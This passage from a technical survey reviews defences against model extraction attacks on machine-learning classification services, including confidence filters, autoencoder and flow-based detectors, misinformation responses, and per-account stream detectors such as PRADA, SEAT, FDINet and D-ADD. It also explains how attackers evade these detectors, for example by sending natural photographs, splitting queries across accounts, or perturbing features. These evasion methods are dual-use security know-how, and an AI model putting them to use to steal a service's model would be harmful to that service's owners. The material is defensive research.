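In the example, the noise gets exactly the same confidence as the stop sign because its raw scores are all lower by 6, and softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. An input that strongly resembles a stop sign can therefore get the same probabilities as one that resembles nothing much but is closer to a stop sign than to any other class. The network has no class for "none of these", so the probabilities of the existing classes must add up to one even for noise.

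Training doesn't correct this, because it rewards confidence about real signs and the training set contains no noise, so nothing lowers the network's confidence in noise. The network's structure can also raise that confidence. A network of ReLU units, the on-off units described earlier, behaves like a linear function wherever no unit switches. If an input moves far enough in one direction, the units stop switching, and the gap between the two highest raw scores then usually grows in proportion to the distance. With two classes, a gap of 1 means 73% confidence and a gap of 5 means 99.3%. Pixels have a limited range, so an image can't move arbitrarily far, but a strange image can still produce a large gap.

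Text models have the same problem. In experiments by Krishna and colleagues, a BERT classifier predicted with 99.89% confidence that one random string of words contradicted another.

Maximum softmax probability can still be useful. Kariyappa and Qureshi plotted it for a CIFAR-10 classifier and found that confidence was generally high on ordinary test images and lower on two kinds of attack query, photographs from a related collection and altered versions of real images. To widen the gap, they trained their target models with a technique called outlier exposure. During training, the network also sees pictures from an unrelated collection, and an extra penalty pushes it towards giving every class the same probability on them:

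$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{own data}}\big[L(T(x),y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\big[L(T(x'),\text{uniform})\big].$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, $T$ is the target model, and $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count. The service has to choose the outliers in advance, but the attacker may send queries quite different from them.

### A filter trained on photographs

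Atli, Szyller and colleagues gave the trained-classifier approach its most thorough test in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019). They built five target models and defended them against Knockoff Nets, an attack that sends ordinary photographs unrelated to the target's task. The attacker's photographs came from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories.

To build the filter, Atli and colleagues took ResNet-101, a 101-layer network already trained to recognise ImageNet categories, and replaced its last layer with a logistic regression, keeping the other layers fixed. They trained the regression to separate the target model's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs, 90 per category. Because each image's features are computed only once, an ordinary processor can train the regression in minutes. An earlier version, a 34-layer network trained from scratch,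 caught 94% of the attack queries against the bird classifier but accepted only 80% of ordinary ones. Starting from pretrained features raised acceptance to 93% and lowered detection by one percentage point.

The main test used the target's test images as customers' queries and another 10,000 ImageNet photographs as the attacker's. The last two columns show how many attack queries two of the simpler scores caught when set to accept the same share of ordinary queries.

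| Target's task | Ordinary queries accepted | Attack queries caught | Max. softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 99% | 99% | 42% | 71% |
| Eye disease from retina images | 99% | 99% | 1% | 98% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 96% | 96% | 28% | 89% |
| 200 bird species | 93% | 93% | 48% | 19% |
| 256 kinds of object (Caltech-256) | 56% | 63% | 87% | 59% |

The results depend on how much the attacker's pictures overlap with the target's subject. ImageNet contains no retina scans and no category of German traffic signs, so nearly any difference reveals the attacker. It does contain birds, but only 1% of the 200 species names match its categories. For Caltech-256, a general collection of everyday objects, 42% of the category names match. An ImageNet photograph of an object that Caltech-256 also covers is not really OOD, so a filter has no sound basis for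 refusing it.

The figures for Caltech-256 are even worse than they look, because a filter that accepts only 56% of ordinary queries could catch 44% of the attack by flagging pictures at random. Maximum softmax probability caught 87% at that setting, but no customer would tolerate so many refusals. When Atli and colleagues required 95% acceptance, maximum softmax probability caught 13% of the attack and the Mahalanobis distance caught 5%, which is no better than chance. They conclude that the filter suits services with a narrow task, not general-purpose classifiers with thousands of categories.

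The 1% for retina images is also no better than chance, probably because the retina classifier often had low confidence on real scans, of which it classified only 71% correctly. To let 99% of those scans through, the service has to set the confidence threshold so low that almost any photograph passes. The Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem because it compares features instead of confidence, and it caught 98%. But on birds it caught only 19%, far fewer than maximum softmax probability, so neither simple score is a safe default.

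Atli and colleagues checked whether training and testing the filter on photographs from the same collection had inflated its results. They used 20,000 photographs from another public collection, OpenImages, and the results hardly changed. However, some of the filter's success on traffic signs and CIFAR-10 may come from telling blurred pictures from sharp ones. The pictures for these two tasks are only 32 pixels wide, and the researchers enlarged them to 224 pixels, which makes them blurry. That would help explain why the filter did better on CIFAR-10 than on birds, even though ImageNet has many pictures similar to CIFAR-10's cats, dogs and trucks.

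The experiment used only photographs as attack queries, so it does not show how the filter would treat noise or generated images. A logistic regression draws a single flat boundary through feature space, and noise could fall on either side of it. Atli and colleagues expect the filter to fail against an attacker whose pictures resemble the target's training data.

### A filter for nonsense text

Krishna and colleagues built a comparable filter for two of their text services, one that compares two sentences (MNLI) and one that finds answers in a paragraph (SQuAD). The filter took the target model's raw scores and last-layer features as input. They trained it on genuine examples labelled "real" and the attacker's partly nonsensical Wikipedia-based queries labelled "fake".

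On new queries of the same kind, the filter was right 99.3% of the time for MNLI and 98.8% for SQuAD. It also recognised kinds of nonsense it had not seen in training. Its accuracy was 99.1% for MNLI and 99.9% for SQuAD on queries made entirely of random words, and 87.4% and 99.7% on genuine examples with their words shuffled. The MNLI figure for shuffled examples may be lower because shuffling keeps all the right words, so only the grammar looks wrong.

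An attacker who knows about the filter could search for nonsense that gets past it. Krishna and colleagues consider it difficult to build a filter that catches every kind of fake query, because each filter is trained on particular kinds. They recommend such filters only where attackers can't easily collect real queries, and warn that a filter may flag honest customers whose texts come from an unusual field. For instance, a customer may ask a sensible question about a legal contract when the model was trained on encyclopedia articles.

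A service can also build the filter into the model. In SQuAD 2.0, a version of the question-answering data, a third of the questions have no answer in the paragraph, and a model trained on it learns to mark such questions as unanswerable. Krishna and colleagues found that such a model marked 97.2% of the random-word queries and 78.6% of the Wikipedia-based ones as unanswerable. The surrogate trained on random words scored 26.6 F1 on answerable questions, compared with 82.1 for the target. The surrogate trained on Wikipedia-based queries still scored 67.6, because about a fifth of those queries had received real answers. An attacker can also easily spot the questions marked unanswerable and discard them before training.

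### Detectors that need no examples of attacks

A trained filter or outlier exposure works best if the attacker's queries resemble the examples the service used. Some newer detectors learn only what normal inputs look like. One of them, *SAME* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), uses a masked autoencoder, a network that fills in covered parts of an image. The service trains this network on the target model's training images, then uses it to rebuild each query from an incomplete version. A network trained only on traffic signs should rebuild another sign well and a cat badly.

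That test misses altered copies of real images, like those Papernot and colleagues used, because the autoencoder rebuilds them almost as well as the originals. Xie and colleagues therefore train an auxiliary model, which does the same task as the target but learns from rebuilt images. An alteration designed around the target's decision boundaries tends to make the two models disagree. The final score combines both signs:

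$$S(x) = \alpha\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert T(x)-A(\hat{x})\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt image, $A$ is the auxiliary model, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

Xie and colleagues report the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of attack queries. In the CIFAR-10 test with 6,000 queries, their detector's rate was 12.5% against generated images, 44% against unrelated photographs and 57% against altered real images. The corresponding rates for outlier exposure were 44%, 61% and 64%. (These figures come from the paper's results table; its text gives higher overall scores for the same test.) The detector improves on outlier exposure, but a service could hardly refuse 44% of its customers' queries to stop an attacker who sends photographs. The detector did much better on handwritten digits, with a rate of 1.3% against images from another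 collection and no false alarms against generated ones.

The *FlowGuard* detector estimates how probable an image is under the distribution of normal inputs. It uses a normalizing flow, a network that gradually turns random noise into realistic images and can also run backwards. To score a query $x$, the service runs the flow backwards until it reaches a point $z_0$ in the noise, and computes

$$\ln p(x) = \ln p_0(z_0) - \int_0^1 \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial z}(z_t,t)\right)dt.$$

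The first term measures how typical $z_0$ is of the noise the flow starts from. The second corrects for how much the flow $v$ stretches or squeezes the space along the way. Queries with too low a value do not reach the target model.

In one illustration, five ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures scored between about 8,500 and 16,900, while five queries from MAZE, a data-free attack, scored between about −1,500 and −1,350. For each attack, the full test used 200 attack queries and 200 ordinary ones. The detector caught 96.5% of MAZE's queries and all of DisGUIDE's, but also flagged 17% of the ordinary pictures.

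Those results are preliminary. The researchers designed the detector for systems that look for intrusions into energy networks, but they tested it only on CIFAR-10 and ran each condition once. They did not try it on network traffic or against an attacker who deliberately produces queries that look probable. Low probability can also be an unreliable warning sign. The paper cites earlier work in which a model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures. A service therefore has to check the score on its own data.

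### Errors, bans and misleading answers

Once a detector flags a query, the service must decide how to respond. Returning an error is the most honest response, because the customer knows that something went wrong and can take a better photograph, complain or, at Pl@ntNet, switch the filter off. The attacker gets no training example but learns which queries fail and can use that to choose the next ones. A filter that blocked 93% of queries at random would make the attacker send about 14 times as many to collect the same number of answers. In practice the filter does not block at random, so the few queries that pass may all be of one kind, and the surrogate may learn little from them about the rest of the task.

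Xie and colleagues also tried a milder response, proof of work, which requires the sender's computer to solve a puzzle before it receives an answer. The puzzle is harder for queries with more suspicious scores. Honest customers whose queries the detector wrongly flags get a delayed answer instead of none.

Closing the account is the harshest response, and a single flag is poor grounds for it. At a false alarm rate of 7%, as for the bird classifier, an honest customer who sends 100 queries has a 0.07% chance of never triggering the filter, if the filter's mistakes are independent. A service that banned accounts at the first flag would lose practically all its regular customers. Even at a false alarm rate of 1%, it would ban 63% of honest customers within 100 queries. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest banning users when a large fraction of their queries is OOD, which requires the service to keep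 a record for each account.

Their own defence, adaptive misinformation, deceives the attacker instead. The service runs a second network alongside the target, the misinformation model $M$, which is trained to be wrong. If the true label of a training image is $y$, training reduces $-\ln(1 - M_y(x))$, which is smallest when $M$ gives the correct label no probability at all. The service then returns a mixture of the two models' answers:

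$$\text{answer} = (1-\alpha)\,T(x) + \alpha\,M(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{\nu(p_{\max}-\tau)}}.$$

Here $p_{\max}$ is the target's maximum softmax probability, $\tau$ is the threshold, and $\nu$ determines how abruptly the mixture changes. Kariyappa and Qureshi set $\nu$ to 1,000, so almost all of the change happens very close to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, the target's output makes up 99.995% of the answer at a confidence of 0.91 but only 0.005% at 0.89, where the rest is misinformation.

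Kariyappa and Qureshi compared adaptive misinformation with an earlier defence, prediction poisoning, which distorts the answers to all queries. In a test on a classifier of 17 kinds of flower, the attacker sent 50,000 unrelated photographs. When both defences were set to leave the service about 91% accurate, the surrogate reached 63.6% accuracy under prediction poisoning and 14.3% under adaptive misinformation. Distorted answers still resemble the true ones, so a surrogate can learn from them, whereas the misinformation model's answers contain little information about the target. However, the target was 98.2% accurate without a defence, so at these settings customers got about seven more wrong answers in every hundred. They also report settings that reduce accuracy for customers by less than half a percentage point and lower the surrogate's accuracy by up to 40%.

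An attacker might try to identify and discard the false answers. The service gives true answers only when $p_{\max}$ is above the threshold, so a low-confidence answer is probably false. Kariyappa and Qureshi propose adjusting the probabilities so that true and false answers look alike. They also point out that an attacker who kept only the true answers would still have paid for the false ones.

Gurve, Behera and colleagues (2024), in *MisGUIDE*, worry more about honest customers. Their defence flags queries by the Mahalanobis distance, with features from a large pretrained image network, and then gives a random answer only with probability $p$. Otherwise a flagged query gets the true answer. They recommend $p = 0.7$, and compared the result with adaptive misinformation against data-free attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier:

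| | No defence | Adaptive misinformation | MisGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, attack of Truong and colleagues | 88.4% | 14.0% | 22.5% |
| Surrogate, DisGUIDE with probabilities | 94.2% | 13.4% | 24.3% |
| Surrogate, DisGUIDE with labels only | 87.5% | 22.6% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy for ordinary customers | 95.5% | 77.2% | 91.8% |

Guessing would give 10%, so both defences made the surrogates nearly useless. Adaptive misinformation reduced their accuracy further, but it also reduced accuracy for ordinary customers by 18 percentage points, compared with fewer than four under MisGUIDE. MisGUIDE's loss is about what we would expect if the detector wrongly flagged 6% of ordinary queries. The table does not prove that MisGUIDE has the better trade-off in general, because it shows only one setting of each defence, and Kariyappa and Qureshi measured much smaller losses from adaptive misinformation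 in their own tests.

The third row shows that adaptive misinformation still worked when a service with ten classes returned only labels, since a service can return a wrong label as easily as wrong probabilities. *FlowGuard* dismisses the defence for label-only services. That objection is stronger for an intrusion detector with just two labels, "attack" and "harmless", because anyone who realises that an answer is reliably wrong can infer the right one.

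Misleading answers do the most damage when the detector wrongly flags an honest customer's query. A customer whose snow-covered stop sign is classified as "speed limit 80" may act on that answer, whereas one who gets an error knows that there is no answer. Atli and colleagues discuss a different defence that also returns occasional false predictions, and note that some services, such as malware detection, could not accept this.

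### False alarms when attacks are rare

A high detection rate says little about how many alarms are genuine. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 queries a day, of which 1,000 are hostile. A filter that catches 93% of attack queries and accepts 93% of ordinary ones raises $0.93 \times 1{,}000 = 930$ true alarms. It also flags 7% of the other 999,000 queries, which makes 69,930 false alarms. Only one alarm in 76 is genuine. The other laboratory results fare as follows under the same assumption:

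| Detector and task | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Genuine share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atli and colleagues, traffic signs or retina images | 990 | 9,990 | 9.0% |
| Atli and colleagues, birds | 930 | 69,930 | 1.3% |
| *FlowGuard*, CIFAR-10 under MAZE | 965 | 169,830 | 0.6% |
| Atli and colleagues, Caltech-256 | 630 | 439,560 | 0.1% |

A filter that catches 93% of attack queries can flag at most about one in 1,070 ordinary queries if half its alarms are to be genuine. The best filter in the table flags one in 100.

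This problem doesn't show up in most experiments because they use similar numbers of hostile and ordinary queries. Xie and colleagues instead varied the hostile share and measured average precision, which is roughly the share of alarms that are genuine, averaged over all possible thresholds. On CIFAR-10, average precision fell from 94% when half the queries were hostile to 51% when one in a hundred was. The hostile share in the example above is lower still, at one in a thousand.

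The hostile share of a day's queries depends on how fast the attacker sends them. Kariyappa and Qureshi assumed 50,000 attack queries in the flower test, which would take 50 days to send at 1,000 a day. Sending them all in one day would produce 46,500 true alarms and 66,500 false ones, so about two alarms in five would be genuine.

Real false alarm rates may also be higher than those in the table. The researchers' "ordinary" queries came from the same collections as the target's training images, but customers send messier images, such as signs photographed through dirty windscreens, files sent by mistake, and flowers with a bee in the frame.

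How much the false alarms matter depends on what the service does with flagged queries. Briefly delaying 69,930 honest queries a day might be acceptable, but giving that many wrong answers would probably drive customers away. A single flag is weak evidence of an attack, but counting flags across an account separates attackers from customers much better. After 100 queries, the bird filter would have flagged about 7 from a typical honest customer and about 93 from an attacker who sends only unrelated photographs.

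## How a service judges a stream of queries

A stream detector judges many queries together, and the simplest one counts how many of an account's queries a filter flags. Counting can make even the weak Caltech-256 filter of Atli and colleagues useful. After 1,000 queries, an attacker would have about 630 flags and a typical customer about 440. If the filter's mistakes are independent, chance typically shifts either total by only about 15, so a service that investigates accounts with more than 535 flags would almost never be wrong.

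That calculation assumes typical customers. Counting flags averages out random mistakes, but a museum that photographs only antique tools might also collect 630 flags, and sending more pictures wouldn't clear it of suspicion. Counting also fails when the attacker's queries pass the single-query test as often as customers' queries do.

Other stream detectors look for patterns that appear only across multiple queries. An attacker needs thousands of answers and has to choose the inputs by some rule. A photograph of a stop sign looks harmless, as does a copy with every pixel slightly lighter or darker, but five hundred such pairs from one account would be much more suspicious.

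### Distances between queries

The detector PRADA compares an account's queries only with one another, so it needs no model of what a normal input looks like. *PRADA* describes the procedure for each account:

1. The target model classifies the new query, for example as "stop".
2. The service measures the distance from this query to every stored query from the same account with the same predicted class, and records the smallest distance. For images, this is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences.
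3. The service stores the new query for later comparisons only if that smallest distance exceeds a threshold for the class. The threshold is the mean minus one standard deviation of the distances recorded for the stored queries, so the service saves memory by leaving out near-duplicates.
4. Once the account has more than 100 recorded distances, the service discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. It then tests whether the rest follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and repeats the test after every new query.

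Step 4 uses the Shapiro–Wilk test, which computes

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

Here $d_{(1)} \le \dots \le d_{(n)}$ are the sorted distances, $\bar d$ is their mean, and the constants $a_i$ come from the values expected in a normal sample. $W$ is close to 1 for normally distributed distances and lower for other distributions. The service raises an alarm when $W$ falls below a threshold $\delta$.

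Five distances are enough to show the calculation, although PRADA would need more to judge a stream. Suppose an attacker alters images of handwritten digits with the method of Papernot and colleagues, which moves each pixel up or down by a fixed step, here 0.1. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. If we ignore pixels that are already fully black or white, every altered image is exactly $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ from its original. The attacker sends two real sevens that are 6.8 apart, followed by four altered copies. A customer sends six unrelated sevens.

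| Sender | Distance to the nearest earlier query | $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | 5.0, 6.0, 6.5, 7.0, 8.0 | 0.999 |
| Attacker | 6.8, 2.8, 2.8, 2.8, 2.8 | 0.55 |

For five values, the constants are −0.6646, −0.2413, 0, 0.2413 and 0.6646. The attacker's squared deviations from the mean add up to 12.8, so $W = (0.6646 \times 4.0)^2 / 12.8 = 0.55$. The service detects the attacker from the repeated 2.8, even though every image might pass for a seven.

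Theory only loosely supports the test. *PRADA* cites a result that the distance between two random points in a box is almost normally distributed, but that result concerns arbitrary pairs, and the detector uses nearest neighbours. The case for the test therefore rests on experiments. The researchers simulated 30 ordinary customers with 6,000 queries each, and counted a false alarm for any block of 50 queries that triggered at least one alert. The last three columns below give the number of queries each attacker sent before the alarm.

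| Target and threshold $\delta$ | False alarm rate | Noise, then a search for class borders | Altered images, Papernot and colleagues | Altered images, random target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, excluding driving sequences | 5,020 | 430 | 440 |

The full attacks with altered images used 1,600 queries on digits and 6,680 on signs, so most alarms came early. The attack that PRADA missed at the lower threshold used larger alterations, and the distances between its images happened to resemble those between real photographs.

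Raising the threshold caught that attack but also caused false alarms for the dashboard-camera customer. As a car approaches a sign, the camera takes a series of very similar pictures, then a very different series at the next sign. The researchers simulated this with 207 sequences of 30 photographs, which set off many false alarms at a threshold of 0.94. They concluded that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting.

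An attacker who sends only uniform noise could also pass PRADA's test. Some of the simulated "ordinary" customers sent only uniformly random pixels, and they raised no alarm at the thresholds above. In the first attack in the table, the attacker sent 5,000 random images undetected and triggered the alarm only after beginning to search for class borders.

### Near-identical pairs

A service can also count suspiciously similar queries directly. Zhang, Chen and Wagner (2021) proposed *SEAT* (similarity encoder by adversarial training), a detector that uses an encoder, a network that converts each image into a list of numbers. Images that look alike get similar lists. Adversarial training uses deliberately altered images, so that an image altered to confuse a classifier still gets a list close to the original's. The service compares the lists for an account's queries and counts the pairs that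 are nearly identical. Zhao and colleagues explain that the method relies on attack queries and ordinary queries having different patterns of similarity.

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of queries. Fifty queries make 1,225 pairs, and 500 make 124,750. *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) retested SEAT on a CIFAR-10 classifier. SEAT caught 9% of batches of altered images when each batch had 50 queries, and 91% when each had 500.

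### Retests with photographs and generated images

Both detectors look for an attacker who keeps altering the same images. An attacker with a large public collection can send each photograph once, and the distances between these photographs vary in much the same way as those between a customer's queries. In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) queried a CIFAR-10 classifier with photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 other classes. The values of $W$ were slightly lower than for ordinary queries, but the difference was too small for reliable detection.

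Yao and colleagues ran the retest on four tasks, and the table gives their results for batches of 500 queries. The altered images come from the method of Papernot and colleagues, the photographs from Knockoff Nets, and the generated images from the data-free attack of Truong and colleagues.

| Task | Detector | Altered images | Photographs | Generated images | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
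| CIFAR-10 | PRADA | 100% | 28% | 30% | 36% |
| | SEAT | 91% | 55% | 75% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | PRADA | 97% | 0% | 1% | 9% |
| | SEAT | 74% | 65% | 89% | 4% |
| Faces | PRADA | 100% | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| | SEAT | 89% | 0% | 79% | 0% |
| Skin cancer | PRADA | 98% | 28% | 23% | 1% |
| | SEAT | 69% | 62% | 81% | 2% |

On the first three tasks, PRADA flagged an attacker's photographs less often than it flagged honest customers. SEAT did better, but missed every batch of photographs sent to the face classifier. Yao and colleagues used PRADA's published code but built their own version of SEAT, starting its encoder from the target model, so Zhang and colleagues' encoder might have scored differently. They also report that PRADA caught nothing with 50 queries, which was inevitable because its test begins only after 100 distances.

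In another retest, *FlowGuard* reports much better results for PRADA against generated images. When one account sent all the queries, PRADA caught 84% of MAZE's queries and 83% of DisGUIDE's, without false alarms. These figures come from the same small test as *FlowGuard*'s own results. When the 200 attack queries came from 100 accounts, detection fell to zero, which was also inevitable because each account sent about two queries.

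*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) retested both detectors on text queries, and their results varied widely between conditions. All these retests were run by researchers presenting a rival detector, who had more reason to tune their own. Still, PRADA's original record of catching every known attack without false alarms clearly does not extend to attackers who send photographs.

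### The target's training history

HODA (Hardness-Oriented Detection Approach), a detector from 2021, measures how hard an input is by how many passes through the training data, called epochs, a network needs before its answer for that input stops changing. The network may recognise a clear photograph of a stop sign after the first few epochs and keep that answer, while its answer for a sign half covered in snow keeps changing until late in training.

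To measure how hard a new query is, the service needs copies of the target model from different stages of training. If five successive copies label a photograph "30", "stop", "80", "80" and "80", the label settled at the third copy. HODA records this point for each of an account's queries and compares the distribution with that of ordinary customers. A single hard query is unremarkable, but an account looks suspicious if its mix of easy and hard inputs is very different from theirs. An honest customer in a snowy country also looks suspicious unless the service included similar customers when it set its threshold.

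HODA's designers report a high success rate in detecting attackers who have little access to data like the target's, using only 100 queries. The retests by Yao and colleagues, by Mei and colleagues and in *FlowGuard* did not include HODA, so they do not test that claim.

An older monitor estimates what each account could have learned. ACSAC's *Full Program*, from a computer security conference, describes a version that measures how much information a single user or a group of colluding users has gained from queries. In the version that Yao and colleagues retested, the service trains its own surrogate on each account's queries and answers, and checks how often the surrogate agrees with the target.

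This monitor gave high scores to honest customers and very low scores to attackers who sent generated images. Realistic inputs generally make better training data than artificial ones, so an honest customer's queries would also train a good surrogate. The monitor may therefore measure learning correctly and still be useless for identifying who intends to copy the model.

### Distorted features

FDINet, the detector proposed by Yao and colleagues, checks how a query's internal features differ from those of typical training images. For each class, the service selects $K$ training images that the target classifies with high confidence, called anchors. When a new query $x$ arrives and the target assigns it to class $c$, the service computes

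$$I_j^{\,l}(x) = \lVert F^l(x) - F^l(x_{c,j}) \rVert_2,$$

where $F^l$ is the output of layer $l$ and $x_{c,j}$ is the $j$-th anchor of that class. With 100 anchors and five layers, as for CIFAR-10, each query yields 500 distances. A small network classifies this list as ordinary or hostile. The service then calculates the hostile share in a batch of queries from one account, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

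This network's verdict on a single query is unreliable. For traffic signs, it flagged up to 44% of honest customers' queries, compared with an average of 96% for attackers. The alarm threshold was 77%, so an account that sent 50 queries triggered an alarm only if at least 39 were flagged. As with the weak filter at the start of this section, judging queries in batches makes up for mistakes on individual ones.

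With 50 queries per batch, Yao and colleagues report these detection rates:

| Task | Altered images | Photographs | Generated images | Highest false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 80.3% | 100% | 4.1% |
| Traffic signs | 90.3% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Faces | 96.6% | 83.9% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Skin cancer | 92.8% | 88.7% | 99.8% | 0% |

Photographs were hardest to detect on CIFAR-10, because the attacker's collection, CINIC-10, partly overlaps with it. The results for photographs may be too favourable. The detector is trained on examples of hostile inputs, and on three of the four tasks Yao and colleagues took these from the same collection as the attacker's photographs, though they used different images. A real service would have to guess which collection an attacker might use. The two collections differed only for faces, where the detector caught 83.9% of batches of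 50 queries and 93% of batches of 500.

*FlowGuard* reports far weaker results for FDINet on CIFAR-10. The detector caught all of DisGUIDE's queries but only 54.5% of MAZE's, and it flagged 53% of ordinary queries. *FlowGuard* counted individual queries, which may explain some of the false alarms. But larger batches would hardly help against MAZE, because FDINet flagged its queries about as often as ordinary ones. FDINet's perfect scores against other data-free attacks therefore do not hold for all such attacks.

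Yao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how the detector works and has a few of the target's training images. This attacker slightly changes each photograph so that a public network computes similar features for it and one of those images. Detection of the photographs sent to the CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 80% to 51% with one public network and to 32% with another. Detection stayed above 99% for the traffic-sign classifier. Yao and colleagues call the decrease "slight", which is hard to reconcile with the CIFAR-10 figures.

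Finally, FDINet detects accounts that work together. Queries from the same attack tend to produce similar distances to the anchors, so the service compares the average distances of two suspicious accounts with a two-sample $t$-test. If the test finds no significant difference, the service treats the accounts as colluding. In a simulation with 100 accounts, 2 to 20 of which colluded, accuracy exceeded 91% for every attack.

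Yao and colleagues calculate that accuracy only over pairs of colluding accounts, so it does not measure how often the test would link innocent ones. The test also treats a failure to find a difference as evidence of collusion, and differences are harder to find in small samples. Each simulated account sent 50,000 queries, but an attacker who split that many among 100 accounts would send only 500 from each. With so little data, the test could link many unrelated accounts. Even with 50,000 queries per account, it had trouble distinguishing two different attacks that used the same public photographs.

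### An account's recent queries compared with the training data

A service can also compare the distribution of an account's queries with that of normal data, as Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, proposed. The more recent account-aware distribution discrepancy (ADD), from Mei and colleagues, does this with a short window of each account's latest queries. The service groups these queries by predicted class and computes the mean $\mu_a$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_a$ of their features in each group. It compares them with the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of the training images in that class, using the squared Fréchet distance:

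$$d^2 = \lVert\mu_a-\mu_c\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_a+\Sigma_c-2(\Sigma_a\Sigma_c)^{1/2}\right).$$

With only one feature, this becomes $(\mu_a-\mu_c)^2 + (\sigma_a-\sigma_c)^2$, the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the training images of stop signs have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. An account sends a series of images labelled "stop" with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. No single image is unusual, since about a third of all stop signs lie further from the training mean if the feature is normally distributed. But together they give $d^2 = 1 + 0.81 = 1.81$. For a customer whose images have a mean of 5.9 and a standard deviation of 0.9, $d^2$ is only 0.02.

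The malicious score is a weighted sum of these distances over the classes. Comparing class by class protects customers whose queries cover only a few classes, such as a road agency that sends only speed-limit signs. When Mei and colleagues ignored the classes and compared all the features at once, the detector performed poorly for these customers.

Another test used customers whose pictures came from a different source than the training data. The target was a CIFAR-10 classifier. The customers sent photographs from STL-10, which has nine of the same classes, and the attacker sent photographs from CIFAR-100. The table gives the share of attack queries detected when each method accepted 95% of ordinary ones. ADD used a window of 16 queries.

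| Customers' pictures | Maximum softmax | Energy | PRADA | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine classes | 42% | 42% | 51% | 99% |
| Seven classes | 42% | 42% | 18% | 99% |
| Three classes | 42% | 41% | 80% | 98% |

PRADA's results depended heavily on which classes the customers used, while ADD's barely changed. ADD was weaker on handwritten digits, catching 86% of the attack queries, when the customers sent only three of the ten digits and the attacker sent pictures of clothing. Larger windows generally separate customers from attackers better, and harder tasks require them. Mei and colleagues used a window of 256 queries to protect a CIFAR-100 classifier.

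The complete defence, D-ADD, returns a random label whenever the score is too high. With a window of 64 on CIFAR-10, it reduced the accuracy of a surrogate trained on photographs from 87.1% to 10.3%, which is about chance. The accuracy of a surrogate from the data-free attack of Truong and colleagues fell from 91.1% to 10.5%. Customers lost at most 0.09 percentage points of accuracy across five tasks, but they sent test images from the same collections as the training data. Customers with unusual pictures might lose more. A newer version adjusts the features to allow for a general shift in what customers send. These are the designers' own results, and *FlowGuard*'s retest did not include D-ADD.

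### Stored history, accounts and query sources

The detectors differ in how much history they need, but all of them need to know which queries belong together.

| Detector | What the service stores for each account | How it depends on accounts | Query sources tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Many of the original queries | Needs more than 100 distances from one account | Altered images and noise followed by a border search; photographs and generated images in retests |
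| SEAT | Encoded queries | Misses similar pairs divided between accounts | Altered images, photographs and generated images in the retest by Yao and colleagues |
| HODA | Hardness of recent queries | Reported results use 100 queries per sequence | Queries from attackers with little data like the target's |
| FDINet | A count of flags, plus feature distances for the collusion test | Accuracy rose with batch size between 2 and 128 queries per account; the collusion test used 50,000 per account | Altered images, photographs and generated images |
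| D-ADD | Features and predictions for recent queries | Needs a window for each account | Photographs and generated images |

Storage matters most for PRADA. After 6,000 queries, it had kept about 3,000 traffic-sign images for one customer, which took up 28 MB. At that rate, 100,000 customers would require 2.8 TB. D-ADD keeps a window of 64 queries, with 512 features per query and four bytes per feature. That takes about 131 KB per customer, or 13 GB for 100,000 customers. PRADA also has to keep the images themselves, which a service that reads patients' scans may not be allowed to do.

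D-ADD has particular difficulty with new accounts. The service fills each new window with random training images to avoid mistaking first-time customers for attackers. An attacker's first queries therefore have little effect, because the window still consists mostly of those images. Mei and colleagues list attackers with many accounts as a remaining problem. An attacker who spreads 50,000 queries over 1,000 accounts sends only 50 from each, which is too few to start PRADA's test or replace all 64 training images in a D-ADD window.

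## Natural data as a source of accepted queries

Several of the stream detectors that catch altered images do much worse against ordinary photographs, so the simplest way to pass an input test is to send real data. This works better when the photographs match the service's subject. A service that classifies traffic signs can still reject pictures of cats as out-of-distribution, but it should accept pictures of traffic signs because customers send the same kind.

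### Millions of unrelated photographs

In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) assumed an attacker who has only public image collections and receives only labels from the target. They pooled about 3.4 million images, nearly all from ImageNet, and trained the surrogate on the labels the target gave them. The surrogate had the same architecture as the target and started from a public pretrained network. For comparison, they trained surrogates on a much smaller set of related images, once with the target's labels and once with the correct ones.

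| Target's task | Target | Unrelated pictures, target's answers | Related pictures, target's answers | Related pictures, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions (7 classes) | 88.7% | 83.0% | 83.4% | 82.5% |
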